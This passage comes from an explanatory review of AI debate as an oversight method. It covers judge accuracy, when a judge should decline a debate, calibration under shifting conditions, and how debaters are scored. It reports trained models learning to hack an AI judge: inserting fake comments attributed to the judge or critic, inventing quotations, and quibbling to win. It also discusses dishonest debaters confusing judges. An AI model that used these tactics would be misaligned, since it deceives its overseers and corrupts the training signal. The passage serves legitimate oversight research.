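Elasky's models did not learn from the verdicts, so they had no chance to discover what fooled the judge. Debaters in training do learn from verdicts, and they can learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right, which is called judge hacking. A judge that does well at first may therefore do badly once the debaters have practised against it.

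Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using maths problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They froze the judge so that it could not learn from its mistakes. It could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon overtook it.

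Without debate, the model, in the role of Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. With debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure how often Alice and the judge were right, not for this training.

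Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or to Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Bob took part, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice did not learn these tricks. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but her accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. That matters to a developer who has no answer key and can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

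Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Alice fooled this judge sooner without Bob. Adding Bob helped, but this judge was still much less reliable than the normal judge with Bob. Bob often bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

Letting Alice reply to Bob in an extra round partly made up for the judge's weakness. She became almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies fell short of honest argument, since she used capital letters, bold type and accusations against Bob, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In earlier trials, an extra round had not helped the normal judge.

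Even with the extra round, the weakened judge made more mistakes from the start than the normal judge did with one critique. But the two got worse at about the same rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than a judge's initial accuracy. If they are right, Elasky's audit could approve the wrong judge for training, because it measures accuracy before anyone has practised fooling the judge.

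Adding a critic was not enough to prevent judge hacking. In early trials with no limit on length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this, but they also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error, which is a problem when the judge is weak and needs the explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless the debaters are restricted.

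Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more whenever Alice lost. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, when he had learned to quibble about the wording of the problems. Kenton and colleagues also tried letting debates end in a draw, but in these preliminary trials Alice did no better than she had without Bob. This is mildly discouraging for letting judges decline debates, although a draw, unlike a declined debate, does not send the case to a fallback.

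A critic may also recognize the right answer but fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn what worked, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change. Elasky's condition that the critic be better than the judge is therefore not enough, even when the critic has been trained for the job.

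### People and language models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human judges with weaker AI judges on questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns per side, and chose again. In one debate, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic air travel, and the false one was that the policy had concerned exploratory research. About half the people began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

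People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. But the debate readers had started well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and they finished not far above it. When Carro and colleagues asked a different group about a related question after the debate, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

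The table adds the language models that judged without instructions to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
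| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma-3-4B was right nearly three-quarters of the time before it read the arguments, but no more often than chance afterwards. It is the clearest case of a judge that should have declined the debates and answered by itself. Two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also got worse, though not significantly.

The paper's title makes the models sound worse than these figures do. The five larger models were all more accurate than people, before and after the debate. The facts were probably in their training data, so they had little to learn from the debate.

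Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, so that they would have something to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 52.3% to 50.8%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed. It is hard to know how much these results reflect real changes of mind, because the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and different models may have balanced the two differently.

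The people who were less confident before the debate improved by about four percentage points more than the others, but this difference could also be chance. Confidence after the debate was a better guide. Of everyone who judged after reading a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An unsure person may therefore have good reason to hear the debate, and has more reason to decline if still unsure afterwards.

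Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. There was some sign of this in the 2024 results. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been too close to the debaters and Gemma-3-4B too far behind. Other judges do not fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 is newer and more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so it was presumably even closer to the debaters, but it improved. People presumably had the largest gap, and they improved the most. Carro and colleagues call their explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap on its own.

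### Why strength alone is a poor test

These experiments disagree partly because the researchers compared debate with different alternatives. A judge can do better with debate than with a one-sided consultant and still do worse than it would have done alone. Gemma 7B did this on the questions without a hidden article in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues. A developer deciding whether a judge should decline needs to compare debate with the actual fallback. If the fallback is the judge's own answer, doing better than consultancy is little evidence that the judge should accept the debate.

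The tasks also differed. A judge can check a claim that a program fails when its input is 0, but if it can't look up American aviation policy in the 1970s, it can only decide which debater to believe. This may be why a critic helped Gemini 3 Flash with puzzles it could rarely solve, while a debate about facts left Gemma-3-4B worse off.

Weak judges have the most to gain from debate because they miss errors that a critic can point out, but they are also the easiest to mislead because they may not notice when the critic invents an error. This is consistent with Elasky's experiment, where making the judge stronger reduced the gain, and with the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where making the judge weaker led to more judge hacking.

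If a developer excused from debate every judge that could solve fewer than half the tasks by itself, the rule would be right about only one of Elasky's five judges. It would excuse Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, which both gained a great deal from debate, and keep gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, which gained nothing. A 60% cut-off applied only to code would sort the three code judges correctly, but with so few judges this could be luck.

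Below some level of ability, a judge may still get no help from any debate, because a judge that can't check a single step can't use a critic's best point. The results for Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B are consistent with such a threshold. But a low score is a better reason to test a judge than to excuse it. The developer can measure whether the judge is more accurate with a debate than without one on the same kind of task, and measure again during training in case the debaters have learned to fool it.

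Such tests only measure a judge's average performance. A judge that passes will still meet some debates it cannot follow, and it can decline them only if it recognises them itself. The gpt-oss-20B judge that overlooked the input of 0 gave no sign of doubt.

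## How a judge can tell when to decline

A judge should decline a debate when declining is likely to do less harm than its verdict. To apply this rule, a developer needs to know how much harm declining does and how likely the judge is to be right. The developer can work out the harm with some arithmetic, but the judge's chance of being right is harder to find out because its confidence can be just as high after a debater has misled it.

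### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems. Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, a right verdict costs nothing and declining costs c. If the judge's preferred answer has probability p of being right, giving that verdict has an expected cost of 1 − p. The judge should therefore decline when

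p < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, meaning the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake. The judge should then rule only if it is more than 80% sure, and it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96% sure. In a debate between two answers, the more likely answer always has at least an even chance of being right, so the judge should never decline if the penalty for declining is more than half the penalty for a mistake.

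In AI debate, the cost of declining depends mostly on the fallback. Suppose the fallback is right with probability f, and running it costs k on the same scale. Then c = (1 − f) + k, and the judge should decline when

p < f − k

If the fallback is right 65% of the time and running it has no downside, the judge should decline whenever its own chance of being right is below 65%. If running the fallback is a twentieth as bad as a wrong verdict, the cut-off drops to 60%.

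The penalty for declining can vary between debates, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a penalty that depends on the case. The penalty is low for the median program, which somebody can simply test, but high for a research plan if the only fallback is a month of an expert's time.

Developers who can't say how bad declining is compared with a wrong verdict can instead set a maximum error rate for the judge's verdicts and ask for as many verdicts as possible within it, or set the coverage and ask for as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The judge gives a verdict when its risk of error is below a cut-off, and only the position of the cut-off changes.

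### One hundred debates

Suppose a judge gives verdicts in 100 debates and gets 70 right. Its confidence is high in 60 of the debates, where it gets 51 right, and low in the other 40, where it gets 19 right.

If the judge had declined those 40 debates, its coverage would have been 60%, and its accuracy on the debates it decided would have risen from 70% to 85%. Its error rate on decided debates, called the selective risk, would have halved from 30% to 15%. Whether declining was a good idea would still depend on what happened to the 40 declined debates.

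| What happens | Right verdicts by the judge | Right answers by the fallback | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge decides all 100 | 70 | – | 70 |
| It declines 40, and the fallback is right 65% of the time | 51 | 26 | 77 |
| It declines 40, and the fallback is right 40% of the time | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| It declines 40, and nobody decides them | 51 | – | 51 |

The judge would have got 47.5% of the 40 debates right by itself, so declining raises overall accuracy only if the fallback does better. When the judge declines, its accuracy on the cases it does decide is 85%, even when declining lowers overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at the 85% would not notice the drop.

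Chow's rule requires the true probability that the judge is right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this probability is usually unknown in real problems. A developer has to estimate it or find a rule that doesn't require it.

### Searching before declining

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had small language models mark another model's answers to factual questions as true or false, without an answer key. The method tries to keep the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a limit the developer chooses, such as 20%.

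The developer first needs some questions with known answers. The judge marks an answer to each one "True" or "False", and the software records the probability the judge gave each label. The judge is very uncertain if the split is even and hardly uncertain if it is 99 to 1. The developer then tries different cut-offs for uncertainty, above which the judge would decline, and counts how many verdicts the judge would give at each cut-off and how many would be wrong.

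A low error count could be luck, so the developer calculates how high the true error rate might be. A judge that makes no mistakes in 20 verdicts could still have a true error rate of 14%, at 95% confidence. The developer then picks the cut-off that allows the most verdicts while this pessimistic estimate stays within the limit.

When the judge is too uncertain about a new case, the software searches the web for the question and shows the judge the top three results. The judge then tries again and declines if its uncertainty is still above a separate cut-off. The question in one case was which North African country's flag is just green. The answering model said Chad, and the judge agreed, describing Chad's flag as a solid green rectangle. The judge changed its verdict after reading search results about Libya's old flag.

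Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on four sets of 2,000 questions, with answers from two models. In all 32 combinations, the average error rate stayed within the limit. Even a weak judge could stay within the limit by declining more often. With a limit of 5%, every judge declined at least 98% of the cases in the two hardest sets.

With a limit of 20%, Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter judge, could decide only 5% of the cases in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several pages. Searching raised its coverage to 74%. Asking the judge whether its own verdict was right, without giving it new evidence, raised coverage only to 7%.

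Most of the improvement may have come from the new search prompt, although Badshah and colleagues attribute it to the evidence. When they gave the judge that prompt with no search results in it, coverage still reached 57%.

The guarantee holds only for a pair of cut-offs chosen in advance, but Badshah and colleagues tried many pairs on the same questions and kept the one with the highest coverage. Restoring the full guarantee requires a correction that cut coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on another hard set. They consider the correction much too strict, and error rates did stay within the limit without it.

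### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model called JEV, which gives a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. It costs about 4 cents per thousand judgments, compared with about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When JEV's confidence is low, GPT-6 judges the case without seeing JEV's verdict.

JEV mostly had to choose the better of two responses. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and Li and colleagues averaged the two probabilities. If JEV gave a response a 97% chance of being better when it came first and 75% when it came second, the average would be 86%. That is below the 90% cut-off, so the pair would go to GPT-6.

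They used 96 pairs with known answers to choose the cut-off that left the most cases to JEV while keeping the combination of JEV and GPT-6 no more than two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. They then applied it to 1,610 new pairs. JEV declined 31.5% of them, including 85% of those it would have got wrong. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone and 90.9% for JEV alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. It could beat GPT-6 because the two models made different mistakes.

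The saving was smaller in a test on two new sets of questions, where JEV was weaker. JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. JEV was still good at selecting which cases to pass to GPT-6, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. But JEV passed on 74% of the cases, so asking it first saved only about a quarter.

The fallback is also less accurate on the declined cases than it is overall. In an analysis of 4,850 judgments, GPT-6 was right 90% of the time overall but only 75% of the time when JEV was less than 90% confident. JEV was right in 68% of those cases. A developer who put GPT-6's overall accuracy into Chow's rule would expect accuracy on the declined cases to rise by 22 percentage points, when the real gain was 7.

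### Overruling only with evidence

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a method that checks the judge's choice against retrieved documents instead of relying on the judge's confidence. A small model answers a question several times, and a judge picks the answer it prefers. The most common answer stands unless the judge's choice appears word for word in the documents retrieved for the question and the most common answer does not. If neither appears, the system can use an answer worked out in a separate step, provided that answer is in the documents.

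Zhang and colleagues chose the rule before testing it on just 30 questions. The judge alone got three right, the model's first answer was right on four, the most common answer was right on six, and the rule got eight. The rule kept the most common answer on 22 of the 30 questions and never replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

With so few questions, the rule's lead of two over the most common answer could easily be chance. On a larger set of 300 questions, the rule was right 17.3% of the time, the judge 15.7% and the most common answer 15.3%. The rule also did best on 500 arithmetic problems, but there it used a separately checked calculation whenever one was available, so that result is weak evidence on whether restraining the judge helped.

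Most debates have two sides and no majority, so the rule would need a different default. For a disputed program, the default could be the judge's own opinion before the debate, and the critic could overturn it by supplying an input on which the program fails. The software would run the program on that input to check. Searching the source text for the exact words quoted would also catch a critic that invents quotations, as Bob did in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

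However, finding an answer's words in a document is weak evidence that the answer is true. An article about Qatar might mention Dubai, so the check could wrongly accept Dubai as Qatar's capital. The check also rejects right answers that the documents express in different words. And it doesn't help when neither side can offer anything to check, as in a dispute over whether a line of research looks promising.

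### Why guarantees can fail in debate

A guarantee based on past cases assumes that future cases will resemble them. Badshah and colleagues say that a developer must recalibrate after any change to the task, the judge or the model whose answers it marks. In debate training, every update changes the debaters, moving them towards whatever persuades the judge.

Suppose the judge in the earlier example still declines when unsure, while the debaters go on training. They learn to make it confident in 20 of the 40 debates that used to leave it unsure, and it gets only 8 of those 20 right. It now gives 80 verdicts, of which 59 are right, so its error rate on decided cases rises from 15% to 26%. Counting the declined cases, which go to a fallback that is right 65% of the time, the total number of correct outcomes falls from 77 to 72. A developer without an answer key would see only the rise in coverage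 from 60% to 80%, which looks like progress.

A test by Li and colleagues suggests that confidence fails in roughly this way. They used pairs of responses that differed in how elaborately they were written. In cases where JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 1.5% of the time when the right response was more elaborate and 7.9% of the time when the wrong response was. Debaters who learn that elaborate writing wins could produce many more cases of the second kind.

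Other models' opinions can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models to give a list of answers that included the right one 90% of the time. That rate dropped to 74% when other models unanimously asserted a wrong answer.

Even when nobody is trying to mislead a model, as a dishonest debater would, a change of conditions can push its errors above the limit. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set cut-offs meant to keep errors below 10%, then changed the subject, the mix of right answers or the list of options. Errors exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their best method, and in 5 to 15 when they used only the probability of the most likely answer. They say that no guarantee is possible for changes the developer has not seen.

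*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested cases arriving in a deliberately awkward order. A fixed cut-off exceeded the error limit in 14 of 16 settings. The paper's method never exceeded it, but declined every case in 9 of the 16. It also relied on a program that could check with certainty whether each answer was right, which a developer overseeing long research plans would not have.

Debate does not always make judges overconfident. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) measured people's calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People's scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Apparently, an opponent can also give people reasons to doubt what they are told.

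The developer could also recalibrate the judge during training, using debates between the latest versions of the debaters. This takes a steady supply of questions with known answers. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is below 10%, the developer needs at least 29 verdicts from it without a mistake, and many more if it makes even one.

### Rules by category and rules for each case

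A developer could have the judge decline every debate of a certain kind, such as those about research plans. A debater can't avoid this rule by making the judge confident. Like the English rule on maimed accusers, it is also easy to apply, as long as everybody agrees which debates it covers.

For some tasks, a judge can't use its confidence to decide when to decline. Li and colleagues had models judge general prose responses with no reference text to check them against. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, little better than chance, but its average confidence was 91%. GPT-5.4 did about as badly and was even more confident. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so having it decline below some level of confidence would not have made it more accurate. Many debate speeches are also general prose with no reference text.

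Where a judge's confidence does carry some information, declining whole categories discards good verdicts. A case-by-case rule can keep them, but the confidence cut-off should suit the category. Li and colleagues used 96 calibration pairs to choose a cut-off of 70%, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback. The judge and fallback together scored 0.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on the easier of two sets, but 4.8 points lower on the harder one, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs.

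In simulations with GPT-6 as the fallback, choosing one cut-off for both sets lowered accuracy by more than two points in nearly half the trials. A more cautious calculation, which allowed for the chance of a misleading sample, reduced the share of such trials to about 5%. Combining that calculation with a separate cut-off for each set reduced it to 0.6%.

Setting a separate cut-off for each verdict on the same task can also help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single cut-off is no longer the best choice when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a different cut-off for each possible answer. If a judge is overconfident mainly when it approves programs, the developer could require 95% confidence to approve a program but only 80% to reject it.

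All this requires putting each debate in the right category. Saeed and colleagues gave each known group of cases its own cut-off and had software assign new cases to the most similar group. They found this made little difference. A developer who already knows which debates concern code and which concern history should have an easier time.

### Asking the judge and testing it

The simplest way to find out whether a judge is unsure is to ask it, but its answer can be unreliable. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a trial in which GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct legal holding (the point of law a case decided) and say how confident it was. When none of the options was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, and its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91%.

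Having the judge decline whenever its stated confidence was below 90% prevented many of the wrong picks. But the researchers needed cases with known answers to find that cut-off. A developer who chose 70% because it sounded cautious would have let most of the mistakes through, because the judge's average confidence was so high.

Asking several times can reveal doubts that don't show in a single answer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used the votes of a panel to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. It measured agreement with the real results by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.14 when the panel decided every case and 0.29 when it decided only the 49% with a wide margin of votes. Requiring a unanimous vote reduced the share of cases decided to 25% but did not improve agreement further.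 The estimates are imprecise, but they give no reason to think that a stricter rule is always more accurate.

A developer can also reverse the order of the debaters and see whether the verdict changes. When Li and colleagues reversed the two responses, JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs. It had been at least 90% confident in only three of those, so low confidence already flagged most of the verdicts that depended on order. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 90% confident in 52% of the verdicts it changed. A judge like Gemini should decline when reversing the order changes its verdict, even if its confidence is high.

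This test does not require an answer key, but a judge can pass it and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer speech will choose the same side in either order. Only questions with known answers, as in Elasky's audit, can expose such consistent mistakes. But an audit gives only an average, so a developer still needs some signal from each debate.

### Before or after the arguments

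If a judge declines before the debate, the debate need not be held and the debaters cannot influence the decision. But the judge may also turn away a debate that would have helped, as a critic helped Gemini 3 Flash with logic puzzles the model could rarely solve alone. Being unsure of the answer beforehand is therefore a poor reason to decline. A better one is having done badly in earlier debates of the same kind.

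After the debate, the judge knows whether it could follow the arguments. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's confidence at this stage was the better guide to whether they were right. An early deadline, like the one for medieval tenants, would make the judge choose whether to decline before it knew if it could follow the arguments.

But waiting gives the debaters time to mislead the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) discusses why models that debate how to grade an answer may become less reliable. They may fix on an early argument that others kept repeating, or follow whichever model writes most persuasively. The paper offers these as possible explanations and does not measure how much each contributes.

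The developer could record the judge's opinion before and after the debate. Suppose the judge starts out 80% sure that a program works and ends up 95% sure that it fails. If the critic supplied an input and the judge confirmed that the program fails on it, the judge has good reason to give a verdict. If the critic only made a confident claim about how two processes share memory, which the judge had no way to check, the judge should decline even though it is now surer than before. This would apply the rule from Zhang and colleagues to debate, with the judge's first opinion as the default. A developer would need to test the rule with debaters trained against it, since they might learn to supply evidence that passes the check but proves nothing.

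## What declining does to the debaters

A judge that can decline gives the debaters a third possible result besides winning and losing, and training may teach them to aim for it. In the comments under Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a reader asked whether it was better to let the judge abstain or to make it pick an answer every time. Anshuman Radhakrishnan, who had worked on the experiments, replied that abstaining was a reasonable addition and that the team had left it out mainly for simplicity.

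Radhakrishnan added the option to decline mainly because it would make winning harder for a dishonest debater. A dishonest debater would succeed only if the honest debater failed to rebut the dishonest argument, and the judge found that argument good enough and the honest one inadequate. The honest debater's job would become harder too, but Radhakrishnan was willing to accept this because debate already relies on the assumption that honesty has an advantage.

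Suppose the judge finds the honest argument good enough in 80% of debates and the dishonest one in 30%, independently of each other. If the judge rules only when exactly one argument is good enough, the honest side wins 56% of debates, the dishonest side wins 6%, and the judge declines 38%. If the judge had to toss a coin in those 38%, the honest side would win 75% and the dishonest side 25%. Declining takes 19 percentage points from each side, which is about a quarter of the honest side's wins but about three-quarters of the dishonest side's.

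Radhakrishnan also doubted that abstaining was necessary, because Anthropic mainly saw debate as a method for low-stakes settings, where average performance is what counts. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. A judge that tosses coins still rewards the honest side three times as often as the dishonest one. That may be enough to teach honesty, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to run a program that could wipe a hospital's records.

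Anthropic's longer-term plan included undecided debates, under the heading "Graceful failures". In the experiments, two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story that the judge could not read. The winner's reward was the gap between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that gap. If the judge gave the answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the rewards were about 2.2 and −2.2, and if it was evenly split, both were zero. A losing debater could therefore gain by confusing the judge, even though the judge had no way to decline.

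### Stopping at fifty-fifty

The reader's example of a judge that could abstain came from the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues. The debaters, mostly university students with experience in competitive debating, had read a science fiction story. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted.

After each round, these judges gave a probability for each of the two answers and chose whether to continue. When a judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the verdict. Judges could not decline outright, but a judge who was stuck could come close by stopping at 50% for each answer. Michael and colleagues hoped this would let debate "fail gracefully" when the arguments were too complex to follow.

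They scored the judge by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping at once with 50% each scores −1, while giving 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6. An undecided judge should pay for another round only if that round is likely to leave the judge at least 63% sure of one answer or the other.

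Judges averaged −0.89 in the 154 debates between people, slightly better than if they had said 50% each time without reading anything. When GPT-4 supplied the arguments, they averaged −1.20, worse than if they had given up at the start, even though they picked the right answer in 78% of those debates. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of the low score, and the rest presumably comes from a few confident mistakes, which lower the score sharply under this formula.

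Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave its answer. If the judge was 90% sure of the right answer, the honest debater scored −0.15 and the dishonest one −3.32. If the dishonest debater could confuse the judge enough to bring that back to 50%, both would score −1, a gain of 2.32 for the dishonest debater and a loss of 0.85 for the honest one. The debaters' combined score is highest when the judge gives each answer 50%.

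This hardly mattered for the students, because the researchers ranked them separately for honest and dishonest debating. It could matter in training, where one model usually plays both sides. With these scores, the model would get the most total reward by leaving every judge undecided, and it might gradually learn to do so.

Judges also tended to stop too soon. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that had persuaded them. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in these situations. The same requirement would suit a judge about to decline, since one more reply might settle the matter.

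In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Michael said the aim was a judge calibrated enough to avoid serious mistakes on questions it could not otherwise judge. The student debates only partly achieved this, since judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

### What a declined debate pays

The developer has to decide how to score the debaters when the judge declines. Suppose a win scores 1 point and a loss scores 0, and that in 100 debates the honest side wins 55, the dishonest side wins 15 and the judge declines 30. If each side gets half a point for a declined debate, the dishonest side averages 0.30 points per debate.

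Now suppose the dishonest side learns to confuse the judge in 20 of the 55 debates it used to lose, so that the judge declines 50 in total. The dishonest side still wins only 15, but its average rises to 0.40. If a declined debate instead scores zero for both sides, the dishonest side still averages 0.15, but the honest side drops from 0.55 to 0.35, although its arguments are no worse than before.

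| Pay when the judge declines | Honest side, before and after | Dishonest side, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Nothing | 0.55 → 0.35 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| A fine of 0.2 each | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Debate left out of the average | 0.79 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.30 |

Leaving declined debates out of the scoring favors the dishonest side, which can avoid losses by confusing the judge into declining. Penalizing debaters when the judge declines discourages this, but it also penalizes honest debaters whose subject is hard.

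Giving debaters no reward or a penalty when the judge declines has another drawback. If each side gets half a point for a declined debate, their rewards always add up to one, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If both get nothing, their total reward equals the number of verdicts, so both benefit when the judge declines less often. They could achieve that by arguing more clearly, but also by making the judge overconfident, and neither would have a reason to warn the judge that a debate was beyond its ability.

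Awarding half a point for a declined debate also has an advantage. A dishonest debater with a 30% chance of fooling the judge scores 0.3 on average by trying, and 0.5 by getting the judge to decline. If it scored nothing for a declined debate, it would always try to fool the judge. Half a point therefore leads to more declined debates but may also produce fewer wrong verdicts, which is worthwhile if the fallback is accurate and uses few resources. If the judge shares a popular misconception and is about to rule against the truth, an honest debater also does better by persuading the judge that it does not know enough to rule.

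The developer could also wait for the fallback's answer and reward the debaters according to it. If the fallback is right 65% of the time, the dishonest side's average reward still rises from 0.26 to 0.33 when it confuses the judge in those 20 debates. If the fallback is right 90% of the time, the average rises only from 0.18 to 0.20. A dishonest debater has little reason to confuse the judge if the fallback will probably be right.

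Apart from the preliminary trials with draws by Kenton and colleagues, there is little evidence about which of these schemes works best in practice.

### When no verdict counts as a verdict

Some systems need a yes or a no. For example, a program either goes into use or it doesn't, so if the judge declines and nobody else decides, the outcome is set by default. That default determines which debater gains if the judge is confused, much as the nightfall rule in trials by battle over land favoured the tenant, who won if the fight was still undecided when night fell.

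Suppose a proposer defends 100 programs, of which 70 work and 30 are faulty, and a critic attacks them all. If the debates are clear, the judge approves 60 of the working programs and rejects 25 of the faulty ones. The critic would lose those 60 debates but can confuse the judge in 20 of them, and the proposer would lose those 25 but can confuse the judge in 10.

If an undecided program counts as rejected, only the critic has a reason to confuse the judge. The developer throws away 20 more working programs, but no more faulty ones get through. If an undecided program counts as accepted, only the proposer has a reason to confuse the judge, and 10 more faulty programs go into use. Rejection is the better default if using a faulty program does more than twice as much harm as discarding a working one.

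The theory of debate faces the same choice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define a debate about a yes-or-no question in which one side argues for yes and the judge, which they call the verifier, must output 1 for yes or 0 for no. They measure how good the rules are with two numbers:

- Completeness, c. When the true answer is yes, the honest debater for yes gets the output 1 with probability at least c, whatever its opponent does.
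- Soundness, s. When the true answer is no, a dishonest debater for yes gets the output 1 with probability at most s, provided its opponent plays honestly.

Good rules have c above one half and s below it. The definition has no output for declining, so anyone who adds declining must count it as a 0 or a 1. Counting it as 0 does not help a debater arguing for a false yes, but it makes some true answers fail, which lowers c. Counting it as 1 protects those true answers but also accepts more false ones, which raises s.

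Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a model that drafts legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma has cost companies millions of dollars. Someone about to sign such a contract would want a declined debate to count as a no. But someone using debate to pick which of a thousand early ideas to look at first might want it to count as a yes, because looking at a bad idea wastes only a little time.

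A strict default can give a critic a great deal of power. UK AISI sketches a system that does AI research in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a scientific paper. The developers then hold n debates about the paper and use it only if it is judged true in all of them. If a sound paper has an independent 95% chance of passing each debate, it passes ten in a row about 60% of the time. If the critic learns enough tricks to cut the chance per debate to 85%, the paper passes all ten only about 20% of the time.

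Michael and colleagues mention a rule that favours neither side, in which the judge decides only when one side has positively proved its case. Under this rule, a debater cannot win by confusing the judge. But the judge also cannot treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it, which is normally valuable in debate. An honest debater who says that a story never mentions a murder cannot prove it with a quotation, and has to rely on the opponent's failure to find a passage that does.

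### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Obfuscated arguments are the hardest case for all of these rules. Barnes and Christiano described them in *Debate update* (2020), after experiments in which people debated physics questions. Both debaters know the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but even the one who made it cannot say which step is false.

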